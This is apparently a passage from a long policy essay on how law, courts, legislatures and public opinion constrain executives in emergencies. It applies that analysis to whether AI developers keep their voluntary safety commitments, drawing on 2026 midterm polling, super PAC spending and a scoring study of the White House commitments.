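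When an ordinary court is poorly suited to a type of case, the legislature can create a better body to hear it. Britain created a special commission for deportation cases that depended on secret intelligence. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates could see the evidence and challenge it on behalf of the person facing deportation. They generally could not discuss it with that person afterwards, which made it harder to challenge. Dyzenhaus thinks a legal "grey hole", where there is a hearing but it restrains nobody, does more damage than a "black hole", where there is no legal check at all, because the hearing makes the decision look lawful.

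Britain's highest court came close to his ideal in December 2004, when it ruled by eight to one that detaining foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial violated their human rights. The court could not strike down the statute, and the ruling freed nobody, but Parliament replaced the detention power the following March. This is evidence against Vermeule's claim of impossibility, although the ruling came more than three years after the attacks that prompted the law.

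Dyzenhaus also objects to the consequences of Schmitt's theory. In *Schmitten in the USA* (Dyzenhaus, 2020), he recalls that Schmitt published an article in 1934 celebrating the retroactive legalization of murders Hitler had ordered. Schmitt had treated legitimate law as an instrument of ideology, so he had no principled ground on which to resist. This is a serious objection for anyone who recommends the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is wrong about how governments behave.

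Oren Gross, another legal scholar, fears that judges who try to keep emergency action within the law will bend the law to fit, setting precedents that can still be used after the emergency ends. In "Chaos and Rules" (2003), he proposes that officials who believe they must break the law to avert a disaster should do so and openly admit it. The public or its representatives can then ratify the act with an indemnity or a pardon, or punish the official. The rule stays intact, and the risk of punishment gives officials a reason to break it only when the danger is real.

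Lincoln did something like this in 1861. He enlarged the army without authority from Congress, then told Congress that he had taken the measures, "whether strictly legal or not", trusting it to ratify them. Congress ratified them that August.

Presidents almost never admit to breaking the law, as Bradley and Morrison observed, and Gross's proposal cannot work if the official keeps the act secret or finds a lawyer to approve it. A frightened public may also judge poorly. Lee Epstein, Ho and colleagues report in *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court* that George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51 to 86 percent in the week of the September 11 attacks. In a survey that autumn, majorities supported every proposed restriction on rights except holding terrorism suspects indefinitely without charge. Ratification would probably mean more if it came years later, but by then the official might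 be out of office.

Bruce Ackerman's "The Emergency Constitution" (2004) relies on a timetable to limit emergency powers. The executive could act alone only until the legislature could meet. A simple majority could then approve emergency powers for two or three months. After that, the powers would lapse unless a growing share of legislators voted every two months to renew them. If every member of the US Congress voted, the scheme would require the following numbers of votes.

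| Period | Share needed | Senators | Representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two or three months | More than 50% | 51 | 218 |
| Next two months | 60% | 60 | 261 |
| Two months after that | 70% | 70 | 305 |
| Every later renewal | 80% | 80 | 348 |

The president's party could usually win the first vote alone, but it would almost never hold 80 percent of the seats, so long emergencies would need the opposition's consent. Ackerman would also give opposition parties the majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, since they have the strongest reason to look for abuse. His scheme deals directly with non-enforcement because the powers end if nobody acts.

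A fifth of the legislature could also end powers that the country still needed. And the scheme requires legislators to separate emergencies from normal times, which is hard when a threat has no obvious end. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, reject this whole approach, including the idea that the Constitution needs a special regime to save it from the distortions of necessity. Schmitt would ask what happens when a president ignores the deadline. Ackerman can reply that a missed deadline is at least easy to see. It would give opponents the kind of shared signal they need in Weingast's model, though they would still have to be willing to act.

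### Whether judges defer more in a crisis

Vermeule predicted that the more threatened judges feel, the more they defer to agencies. Daniel Epstein (2023), in *Administrative Law Consequentialism*, tested this on 296 lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people sue for government records but exempts properly classified documents. If grey holes appear in a crisis, the government should have won more of these secrecy cases after September 2001.

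The government won 70.7 percent of the 157 cases before the attacks and 74.1 percent of the 139 cases after them. The difference was not statistically significant, even with any partial victory for the person seeking records counted as a government loss. In the Washington courts that hear most administrative disputes, the rate rose only from 69.2 to 70.1 percent. Elsewhere it rose from 72.7 to 80.8 percent, but that change was not significant either.

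Daniel Epstein takes this as substantial evidence against Vermeule, but that seems too strong. He estimates the effect as a rise of 3.7 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 14. A moderate increase in deference would be well within that range. His later period also runs to 2018, so averaging could hide a brief jump. Levey (2013) found a brief jump at the Supreme Court, which became more conservative in civil liberties and criminal cases after the attacks, but only in its 2001 and 2002 terms.

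The figures suggest that judges defer on secrecy even without an emergency, since the government was already winning seven cases in ten. Vermeule could call this a permanent grey hole, but that would weaken his claim that crises make judges relax their review. An essay on Law & Liberty reports a quick look at how agencies use the good-cause exception, which also found a pattern that conflicts with his account, though its author declined to call it research.

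In a larger study, *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005) collected all 3,344 civil rights and liberties cases that the Supreme Court decided in its 1941 to 2001 terms. They examined whether people who claimed their rights had been violated did worse while the country was at war.

Liberal justices happened to dominate the Court during most of the wars, so a simple comparison of win rates would mislead. The researchers instead paired each wartime case with a similar peacetime one. They looked for pairs that matched on the Court's ideology, the year, the lower court's ruling and whether the case had made the front page of the *New York Times*. If the pairs are close enough, any remaining difference in outcomes should be due to the war.

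In wartime, claimants' chance of winning cases unrelated to the war fell by about 10 percentage points, a large drop given that they normally won about half their cases. The drop was 13 points in First Amendment cases, 10 in civil rights cases and 8 in criminal procedure cases, while due process cases showed no clear change. World War II had a consistent effect, but Vietnam had very little. Claimants' chances recovered when peace returned, which is some evidence against the fear that wartime law becomes permanent.

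In cases that arose from the war itself, such as disputes over the draft or war protests, the researchers found no detectable difference between those decided during the fighting and those decided afterwards. This surprised them, since nearly everyone had expected the effect to be strongest there. They suggest that justices in such cases ask whether Congress authorised what the president did, rather than weighing security against liberty. The degree of congressional approval may explain why *Korematsu* and *Endo*, two 1944 cases on the treatment of Japanese Americans, came out differently.

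The finding about war cases is much less certain than the finding about ordinary ones. Only 134 cases in the collection arose from a war, and the matched comparison used 62. The estimated effect was a fall of 1 point with a standard error of 12, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 25 points to a rise of about 23. It could easily be as large as the effect in ordinary cases. The researchers also acknowledge that they developed their explanation after seeing the results.

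Even so, the study is a problem for both sides. Courts do change in wartime, which counts against the view that law stands apart from events. But the Court was no more likely in wartime to side with the federal government when the government was a party, though Vermeule's theory would lead us to predict more deference.

### September 2001 and September 2008

Courts usually see an emergency late and only in part, while Congress acts sooner. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, Posner and Vermeule compare how Congress responded to the September 11 attacks and to the financial collapse of 2008. Both times it delegated large new powers to the executive. They argue that broad political processes rather than legal or constitutional constraints produced this pattern, and that Schmitt's account of lawmaking explains it best.

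In 2001 Congress authorised military force within a week of the September 11 attacks and passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, the following month. In 2008 the House of Representatives voted down the Treasury's plan to buy bad mortgage assets, but passed a revised $700 billion version four days later. The House probably resisted in 2008 partly because President Bush's approval rating had fallen below 30 percent. Many members also didn't want to be seen helping banks a few weeks before an election.

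The Treasury's first draft of the plan created a legal black hole by barring courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions. Congress changed it to a grey hole in the final statute, which allowed courts to set aside arbitrary and capricious decisions but restricted their power to issue injunctions. Politics drove the bargain, but some legislators evidently thought judicial review was worth bargaining for.

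The executive also stretched existing laws. When the Federal Reserve helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008, former Fed chairman Paul Volcker said the Fed had gone to the "very edge" of its lawful powers, according to Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*. That September, the Treasury guaranteed money market funds, using a fund that Congress had created in the 1930s to stabilize the dollar. In December, after a rescue bill for carmakers failed in the Senate, the Bush administration lent the carmakers money that Congress had set aside for financial institutions.

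Philip Wallach, whose book *To the Edge* covers the legality of these measures, agrees with much of Posner and Vermeule's description. In a passage quoted in The New Rambler's *Review of TO THE EDGE*, he writes that officials in 2008 "cobbled together authorities where they could find them". But he adds that no charismatic leader claiming to speak for the whole people emerged. Congress also tightened at least one of the stretched rules within weeks, by barring the Treasury from using the dollar fund for such guarantees again.

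### Governments in the pandemic

Both of those crises were American and centred on Washington. The 2020 pandemic struck almost every government at once, so it offers a much broader test. In "The Bound Executive", Tom Ginsburg of Chicago and Mila Versteeg of Virginia surveyed more than 100 countries during the pandemic's first few months. They describe the conventional view in *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive* as holding that an emergency concentrates power in the executive because nobody else has the speed, information and decisiveness to respond.

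Ginsburg and Versteeg found that courts, legislatures and subnational governments had played important roles during the pandemic. Many legislatures supervised the executive and passed new laws for the crisis, and regional governments resisted central governments. Of the countries whose constitutions provide for a state of emergency, only 43 percent had declared one. They conclude that governance in the pandemic was closer to Madison's ideal of strong checks than to Schmitt's unbound executive.

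A survey of this kind can show that checks operated, but it is weaker evidence of how much difference they made. A court that struck down one rule on church attendance counts as active even if the government kept the rest of its lockdown. The survey also covers the months when people disagreed most about how to respond, so there may have been more resistance than there would be after an attack.

American states fit the older theory better, at least at first. *Binding the Bound* (Weiss 2021) shows that their statutes gave governors virtually all power to make emergency rules, and suggests that this partly explains why so many people resisted the rules. According to *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab 2026), all fifty governors used sweeping powers, and many legislatures then took some of those powers away. Schwab considers this a shortsighted overcorrection, but it shows that legislatures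 were able to take powers back.

Hungary's parliament, by contrast, gave Prime Minister Viktor Orbán authority in March 2020 to rule by decree with no end date. Dyzenhaus compares the law to the one that handed power to Hitler in 1933. Orbán's party already controlled parliament, so the legislature that was supposed to check him approved the law. *Executive Overreach and Underreach in the Pandemic* observes that some leaders elsewhere did almost nothing. Schmitt's theory doesn't address this failure, and freeing executives from law doesn't help when they don't want to act.

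Ginsburg and Versteeg suggest a way to reconcile their results with Vermeule's. They think the standard theories were built on national security crises and may fit other emergencies badly. In a pandemic, a mayor can count the patients in the local hospital, and a judge can read the same medical studies as the health minister, but after a terrorist attack, the government may hold the only evidence.

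### Emergencies that nobody ends

An American president can gain special powers under many statutes by signing a proclamation that declares a national emergency. Congress tried to control this with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the act, an emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, and each house is supposed to meet every six months to consider ending it.

Presidents have routinely renewed national emergencies. The one that Jimmy Carter declared in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, is still in force, as are dozens of others. For about forty years Congress almost entirely ignored its duty to review emergencies every six months, without any court suspending that rule or any lawyer needing to reinterpret it.

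Many of these emergencies do little except support sanctions that both parties favour, so the neglect may partly reflect agreement. But the law also makes it hard for Congress to end an emergency. The 1976 act originally let the two houses do so without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not bypass the president in this way, and since 1985 Congress has had to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed the resolution. The House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short of the required two-thirds.

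Current law is almost the reverse of Ackerman's design, in which 21 senators could end a long emergency by voting against renewal. It lets 34 senators keep an emergency going by refusing to override a veto.

### The emergency tariffs

In 2025 Trump used emergency declarations on a much larger scale. He declared one emergency over drug trafficking and another over trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that presidents had mostly used for sanctions. The act lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency, and the administration stretched that word to include taxing them.

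On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). The majority distinguished the power to regulate imports from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Court had "no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs" (quoted in Padfield 2026, *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court’s Tariff Ruling*). Vermeule would expect a judge who admits this to defer, but Roberts treated it as a reason to keep to the statute's meaning.

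The Court did not rule on whether trade deficits amount to an emergency. Its decision limited only what the president could do after declaring an emergency, and left intact his freedom to declare one.

The final ruling also came more than ten months after the government announced the broadest tariffs in April 2025. Lower courts had found the tariffs unlawful in 2025, but they put their orders on hold while the government appealed, so importers still had to pay, as the encyclopedia article *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* recounts. By the time of the final ruling, the government had collected over $130 billion, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

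Within hours of the ruling, the administration announced replacement tariffs under a narrower power, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 122 caps tariffs at 15 percent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them, while the administration had read the emergency act as limiting neither rate nor duration. The president obeyed the ruling on a policy he cared about greatly and had to use a tool that would expire, although someone who thinks law is a formality could point to how quickly he替replaced one power with another. The case therefore supports the claim that law restrains presidents in a declared emergency, though after a delay that a smaller importer might not survive.

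### How far an AI emergency would resemble these

If Ginsburg and Versteeg are right that the type of crisis matters, much depends on who would handle an AI emergency. Leicht expects control to be concentrated in the security agencies and much of the evidence to be classified. That would recreate the information gap that Vermeule gives as the main reason judges defer. The government has already restricted a model with a national security tool, the export-control letter of June 2026. Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon raised the question of how far judges should defer. If Donohue is right about the direction of the case law, calling a decision a security matter will protect it less in court than it once did.

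The information gap may also be smaller than after a terrorist attack. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues observed that AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models. A developer willing to sue could therefore challenge the government's account of a danger more easily than a Guantánamo detainee could.

A developer can use the same knowledge to declare its own exception. Under its first scaling policy, Anthropic would have judged for itself whether an "extreme emergency" existed, and it did not need a court's permission or a vote in Congress to widen that exception later.

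## Whether public opinion punishes broken commitments

When Anthropic widened that exception, no court or legislature blocked it, so only other people's reactions could have penalized the company. For that to happen, people have to learn about the breach, care about it, agree on who is to blame, and be able to penalize that person or company. If each condition has a 70 percent chance of being met once the earlier ones are, the chance of meeting all four is only 24 percent. A company that would lose 10 units from full public anger should then expect to lose 2.4, so it gains by breaking any promise if keeping it would mean losing more than that.

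### Whether voters object to presidents acting alone

Political scientists have mostly tested whether people care by asking whether voters mind how a president gets something done. In *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018), Reeves and Rogowski described three invented presidential candidates to a nationally representative sample of about 1,700 American adults. One candidate wanted to let doctors at veterans' hospitals prescribe marijuana, another wanted tax breaks for corporations, and the third wanted to send troops to Eastern Europe. The descriptions left out the candidates' parties.

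Some respondents read that the candidate would "work with Congress to pass a bill", and others that he would "act without Congress and use the powers of the presidency". A control group read nothing about the method. Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so the wording should explain any difference between them. The table shows the change, in percentage points, when the candidate promised to act alone.

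| Policy | Support, compared with using Congress | Approval on the issue, compared with using Congress | Support, compared with control | Approval on the issue, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical marijuana | −12 | −19 | −16 | −22 |
| Corporate tax breaks | −9 | −12 | −5 | −11 |
| Troops to Eastern Europe | −3 | −6 | −7 | −12 |

The 3-point fall is too small to distinguish from chance, but most of the other falls are large by the standards of a close election. Acting alone also cut the share of people who thought the candidate respected the rule of law, by 16 to 22 points compared with the control group, and it didn't make him look like a stronger leader.

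People who liked the policy penalized the method most. On marijuana, approval fell 14 points more among the strongest supporters of legalization than among its strongest opponents. Losing supporters is a greater risk for a president, since opponents would probably have voted the other way anyway.

Reeves and Rogowski used invented candidates for a good reason. Presidents avoid acting alone when they expect to be punished for it, so the cases we can observe are mostly ones in which they expected no punishment. But the design also guaranteed that every respondent knew what the candidate would do and whom to blame, while real voters often know neither.

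In *No Blank Check* (2022), Reeves and Rogowski extended the work with national surveys and experiments from 2017 to 2020. They argue that Americans have a lasting dislike of unilateral power that doesn't simply follow party. Voice of the People's *Americans Want To Rein In Presidential Power* quotes Reeves's finding that these views "shifted only slightly" when the president changed. It also cites a later Ipsos/Reuters poll in which 14 percent supported letting a president disobey federal court rulings. In a separate Annenberg poll, support reached about 30 percent when the question mentioned that a ruling could hinder efforts to prevent a terrorist attack.

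In *Checking the American Presidency*, a Law & Liberty reviewer objects that formal checks restrain presidents, not a diffuse attitude among citizens. His examples are the two-term limit and the Administrative Procedure Act, both of which came from a Congress distressed by Franklin Roosevelt's high-handedness. These examples seem to support both sides, because dislike of unilateral power may have done little to restrain Roosevelt himself, who won four elections, but legislators turned it into rules that bound his successors.

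### What criticism and party loyalty do to the penalty

Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner, also political scientists, doubt that voters automatically object to unilateral action. In *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?* (2017), they ran five survey experiments and found that most Americans judged an action by whether it suited their party and policy preferences, and that constitutional concerns mattered much less.

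Congress and the courts can make those worries matter more. *Mobilizing the Public Against the President* (Christenson and Kriner 2017) reports five experiments in which criticism from Congress, on either constitutional or policy grounds, reduced support for executive action across a range of policies. Two further experiments, in the same authors' *The Specter of Supreme Court Criticism*, suggest that even speculation about how judges might respond can have an effect. Their book *The Myth of the Imperial Presidency* (2020) builds on these results to argue that Congress and the courts seldom overturn what a president does but can turn the public against it, and that presidents who foresee this hold back. Christenson argued in an interview with the Niskanen Center that this is why significant executive actions are scarce.

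The two teams disagree less than it first appears. Reeves and Rogowski removed party labels and found that people have a preference about method, while Christenson and Kriner show how easily party can outweigh that preference. The popularity of the policy matters too. *By All Means* (Reeves, Seo and colleagues, 2016) reports six experiments in which people were substantially more willing to let a president act alone when the public agreed with the president's position. A president with a popular policy and a loyal party therefore has little to fear from voters who dislike the method, unless a critic whom those voters trust speaks up.

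An AI company has no loyal party voters to defend it. It also has no official opposition with a standing interest in exposing its broken commitments, although rivals, journalists and former employees sometimes do so.

### What Americans told pollsters about AI in 2026

Concern about AI was high by the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). In the same poll, 23 percent called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). CBS, which interviewed thousands of voters at polling places and in the preceding weeks, also found that over half considered data centres a major factor (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners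 in the 2026 elections*).

The Republican polling firm Cygnal got a very different answer when it asked what had driven people's votes. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, told a webinar that AI came last, at 1 percent (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Both results can be right, because a voter can call half a dozen issues major but has to choose between them when asked what drove their vote. The 56 percent measures concern, so the 1 percent is a better guide to whether AI would make someone abandon a candidate they otherwise liked.

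*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, published in The Conversation, reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed building data centres in their community, including 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers took party, ideology and demographics into account. This doesn't prove that data centres changed votes, since people already moving towards the Democrats may have adopted the party's view as they did so. CBS found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but that Republicans still voted predominantly for their own party.

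Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of support for AI oversight. When respondents to the August survey explained their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. None of these polls included a question about broken commitments, and voters who fear AI may never have heard of a safety framework.

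Voters acted on their views when data centre development was on the ballot. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests, according to Mills. In 27 of those wins, voters approved a restriction or a statement of opposition, and in the other 13 they rejected a proposal that would have helped construction.

Texas comes closest to a test of whether voters punish a broken promise. Governor Greg Abbott, who had earlier wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, found that the state was still issuing some permits, and the state then shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause one "in name only", and he lost the election. All four conditions for punishment were present: an outside group exposed the breach, voters disliked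 data centres, a single governor had made the promise, and he was up for election. The change to the permit system is better evidence than Abbott's defeat, because Republicans lost across the country that night, including the Senate race in Texas, and he might have lost anyway.

### What changed after Jacob Coxon resigned

A public warning from inside a company can give voters information they lack. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's posts spread widely and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Two more safety researchers, one from Anthropic and one from Google, resigned within days, according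 to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*.

Politicians reacted at once. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of Congress, and Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, called for a new regulatory agency. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that Senator Josh Hawley notified OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the breach at Hugging Face. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours.

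Statements of this kind take little effort to make, and several of the proposals predated the alarm. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act dated from July. Senator Bernie Sanders had announced his plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Hawley's investigation concerned an incident from the summer.

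Congress also had little time. The House returned on 14 September with four legislative days left before the campaign, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that an emergency session would lose the race with China. Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by 29 September, when *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bill before the election.

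The best candidate for a changed decision is the White House accord, which Trump and six companies signed that same day. Fifteen days earlier, on 14 September, Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, yet the accord included external audits and board committees. Coxon's warning may well have hastened it, but the Hugging Face breach and the chief executives' own calls for a slowdown were adding to the pressure. The government had also introduced a voluntary security review in early August, so a voluntary agreement was not a large change in policy. Coxon himself told NBC that Congress should let the leading companies regulate themselves while it worked out a longer-term framework.

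The warning plainly made more people pay attention, but its effect on binding decisions is much harder to find. Three months after the resignation, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes an "uphill battle" for the Democrats who will control both houses from January. They haven't settled who would run the effort. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a similar idea to protect their own jurisdictions.

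### What election money bought

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, opposed each other over AI policy in the midterms. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit, which published them while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
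| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Estimates of the total vary. The tracker Tech Influence Watch counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The win rates are also misleading, because Leading the Future gave a lot of money to candidates in safe seats. Donating to a candidate who was going to win anyway may get the donor a friendly hearing, but it doesn't show that the money won the race.

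The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He still lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without electing someone who clearly disagreed with him.

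The two networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge's (2026) analysis of federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Observers Sledge interviewed thought the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. Another, more ordinary explanation is that Leading the Future considered money more effective in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

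Its largest expense in a competitive general election was the $4.8 million that two of its committees spent supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, who lost. Her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In Florida it spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed. Public First helped Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws. Both were elected, but it is unknown whether they needed the help.

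### Why a worried majority can still lose

A large majority can want a rule and still not get it if each member cares only a little. The economist Mancur Olson explained the problem in 1965. Suppose an AI safety rule would be worth $5 a year to each of 200 million adults and would cost five companies $100 million each. The public would gain $1 billion and the companies would lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. But no adult has reason to spend more than $5 worth of effort on it, while each company could sensibly spend tens of millions to stop it.

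American lawmaking adds to the companies' advantage because it is easier to block a bill than to pass one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. Democrats would be 11 votes short in the Senate and 31 short in the House, where Lau and colleagues count 259 Democratic seats.

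The votes on data centres went the other way, and Olson's theory helps to explain why. A data centre's neighbours bear much of the burden, in noise, water and electricity bills, so they have a strong reason to organise. They can see the building and name the developer, and a local ballot measure lets them stop the project without a senator's help. When a company rewrites a clause in its safety framework, nobody has a comparable reason to vote.

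The safety side also has concentrated interests. Public First outspent its rival, by these figures, and Anthropic may gain commercially if the law makes competitors adopt precautions it already takes. Money also has less influence once an issue is prominent. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, expects members of Congress to be much more afraid of their voters than of pro-AI spending. That seems plausible for data centres, where voters have already shown how they will respond. It's less certain for audits and testing, where a legislator can vote for a weak bill and few constituents will notice that it's weak.

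### Staff, investors and customers

Employees know far more than voters about what a company is doing, and replacing them is expensive. OpenAI's staff used this advantage against Brockman, who had committed $50 million to the super PAC Leading the Future and paid half. In leaked Slack messages, employees warned that the donations were damaging the company's reputation and might drive talent to Anthropic, according to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026), summarising Lovely's (2026) reporting in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. About three months after the Bores race, Brockman told staff he had no plans to give the other $25 million. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that he called the super PAC "so much of a distraction".

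All four conditions were met: Brockman's donations were public, many employees objected, he alone was responsible, and the employees could leave for a competitor. But the donations did not break any oversight commitment he had made. The episode shows that staff can change an executive's decision, but not that they can make a company keep its safety promises.

Staff don't always side with the overseers, either. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that over 500 of about 700 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and that Microsoft had made the threat believable by offering a job to anyone who left. Many of the employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that Altman's departure had put at risk. The board had the formal power to remove its chief executive, but the threat of a mass departure forced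 it to take him back.

Investors pushed in the same direction in 2023, when Microsoft and others pressed for Altman's return. They can refuse to invest more, and large ones often see financial information that the public doesn't. They want a return on their money, so they have reason to punish a broken safety promise only if it leads to lawsuits, new regulation, lost customers or departing staff. The rise in Anthropic's shares after it announced a training delay in November 2026 suggests that investors don't necessarily punish caution either.

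Individual customers know the least and have the least power. QuitGPT, a boycott campaign, said in June 2026 that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). That figure is the campaign's own and counts pledges, not cancellations, and many ChatGPT users don't pay for it. The campaign's complaint was also about Brockman's political donations, including $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC. A customer who wanted to punish a broken safety promise would need a competitor with a better record, and Anthropic, the obvious choice, had dropped its own commitment to pause in February 2026.

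## How far AI developers have kept voluntary promises

Seven companies signed voluntary AI commitments at the White House in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 on what they had published about themselves by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent.

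### Scoring the White House commitments

The companies made eight commitments. They promised to have testers attack their models to find dangerous abilities, to tell governments and each other what they learned about risks, to protect their model weights from theft, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models could do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

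Wang and colleagues split these commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. A company earned a point for an indicator only if its own publications showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three in four, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. For instance, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams without specifying what that would involve.

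OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 4 points (13 percent). Scores on individual indicators varied even more.

| What each company promised | Companies that earned the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
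| Report uses for which its models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety team | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, yet the average score was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but 17 percent fits the scores it reports for individual companies.)

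A score of zero can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise and published nothing about it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security might reasonably say nothing about it, since a detailed description could help a thief. Some companies that scored zero develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect.

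High scores are also open to doubt. The average for labelling AI-generated media was 92 percent, partly because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

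The scores are even weaker evidence of whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but that is also how they advertise them. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign already had business practices that fitted the commitments better.

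A researcher measuring the effect of the promise would need to know what each company was doing before it signed and how similar companies that never signed behaved afterwards. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report after six months on what they have done, partly to show whether the commitment changed their conduct, but the White House did not set up such a check.

The original text applied only to models more powerful than any released by July 2023, so it did not cover GPT-4 or Claude 2. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own most powerful model.

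### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The 2024 Seoul commitments were easier to check because they required each signatory to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 AI summit in France. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how the company chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. The UK and Republic of Korea governments added that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

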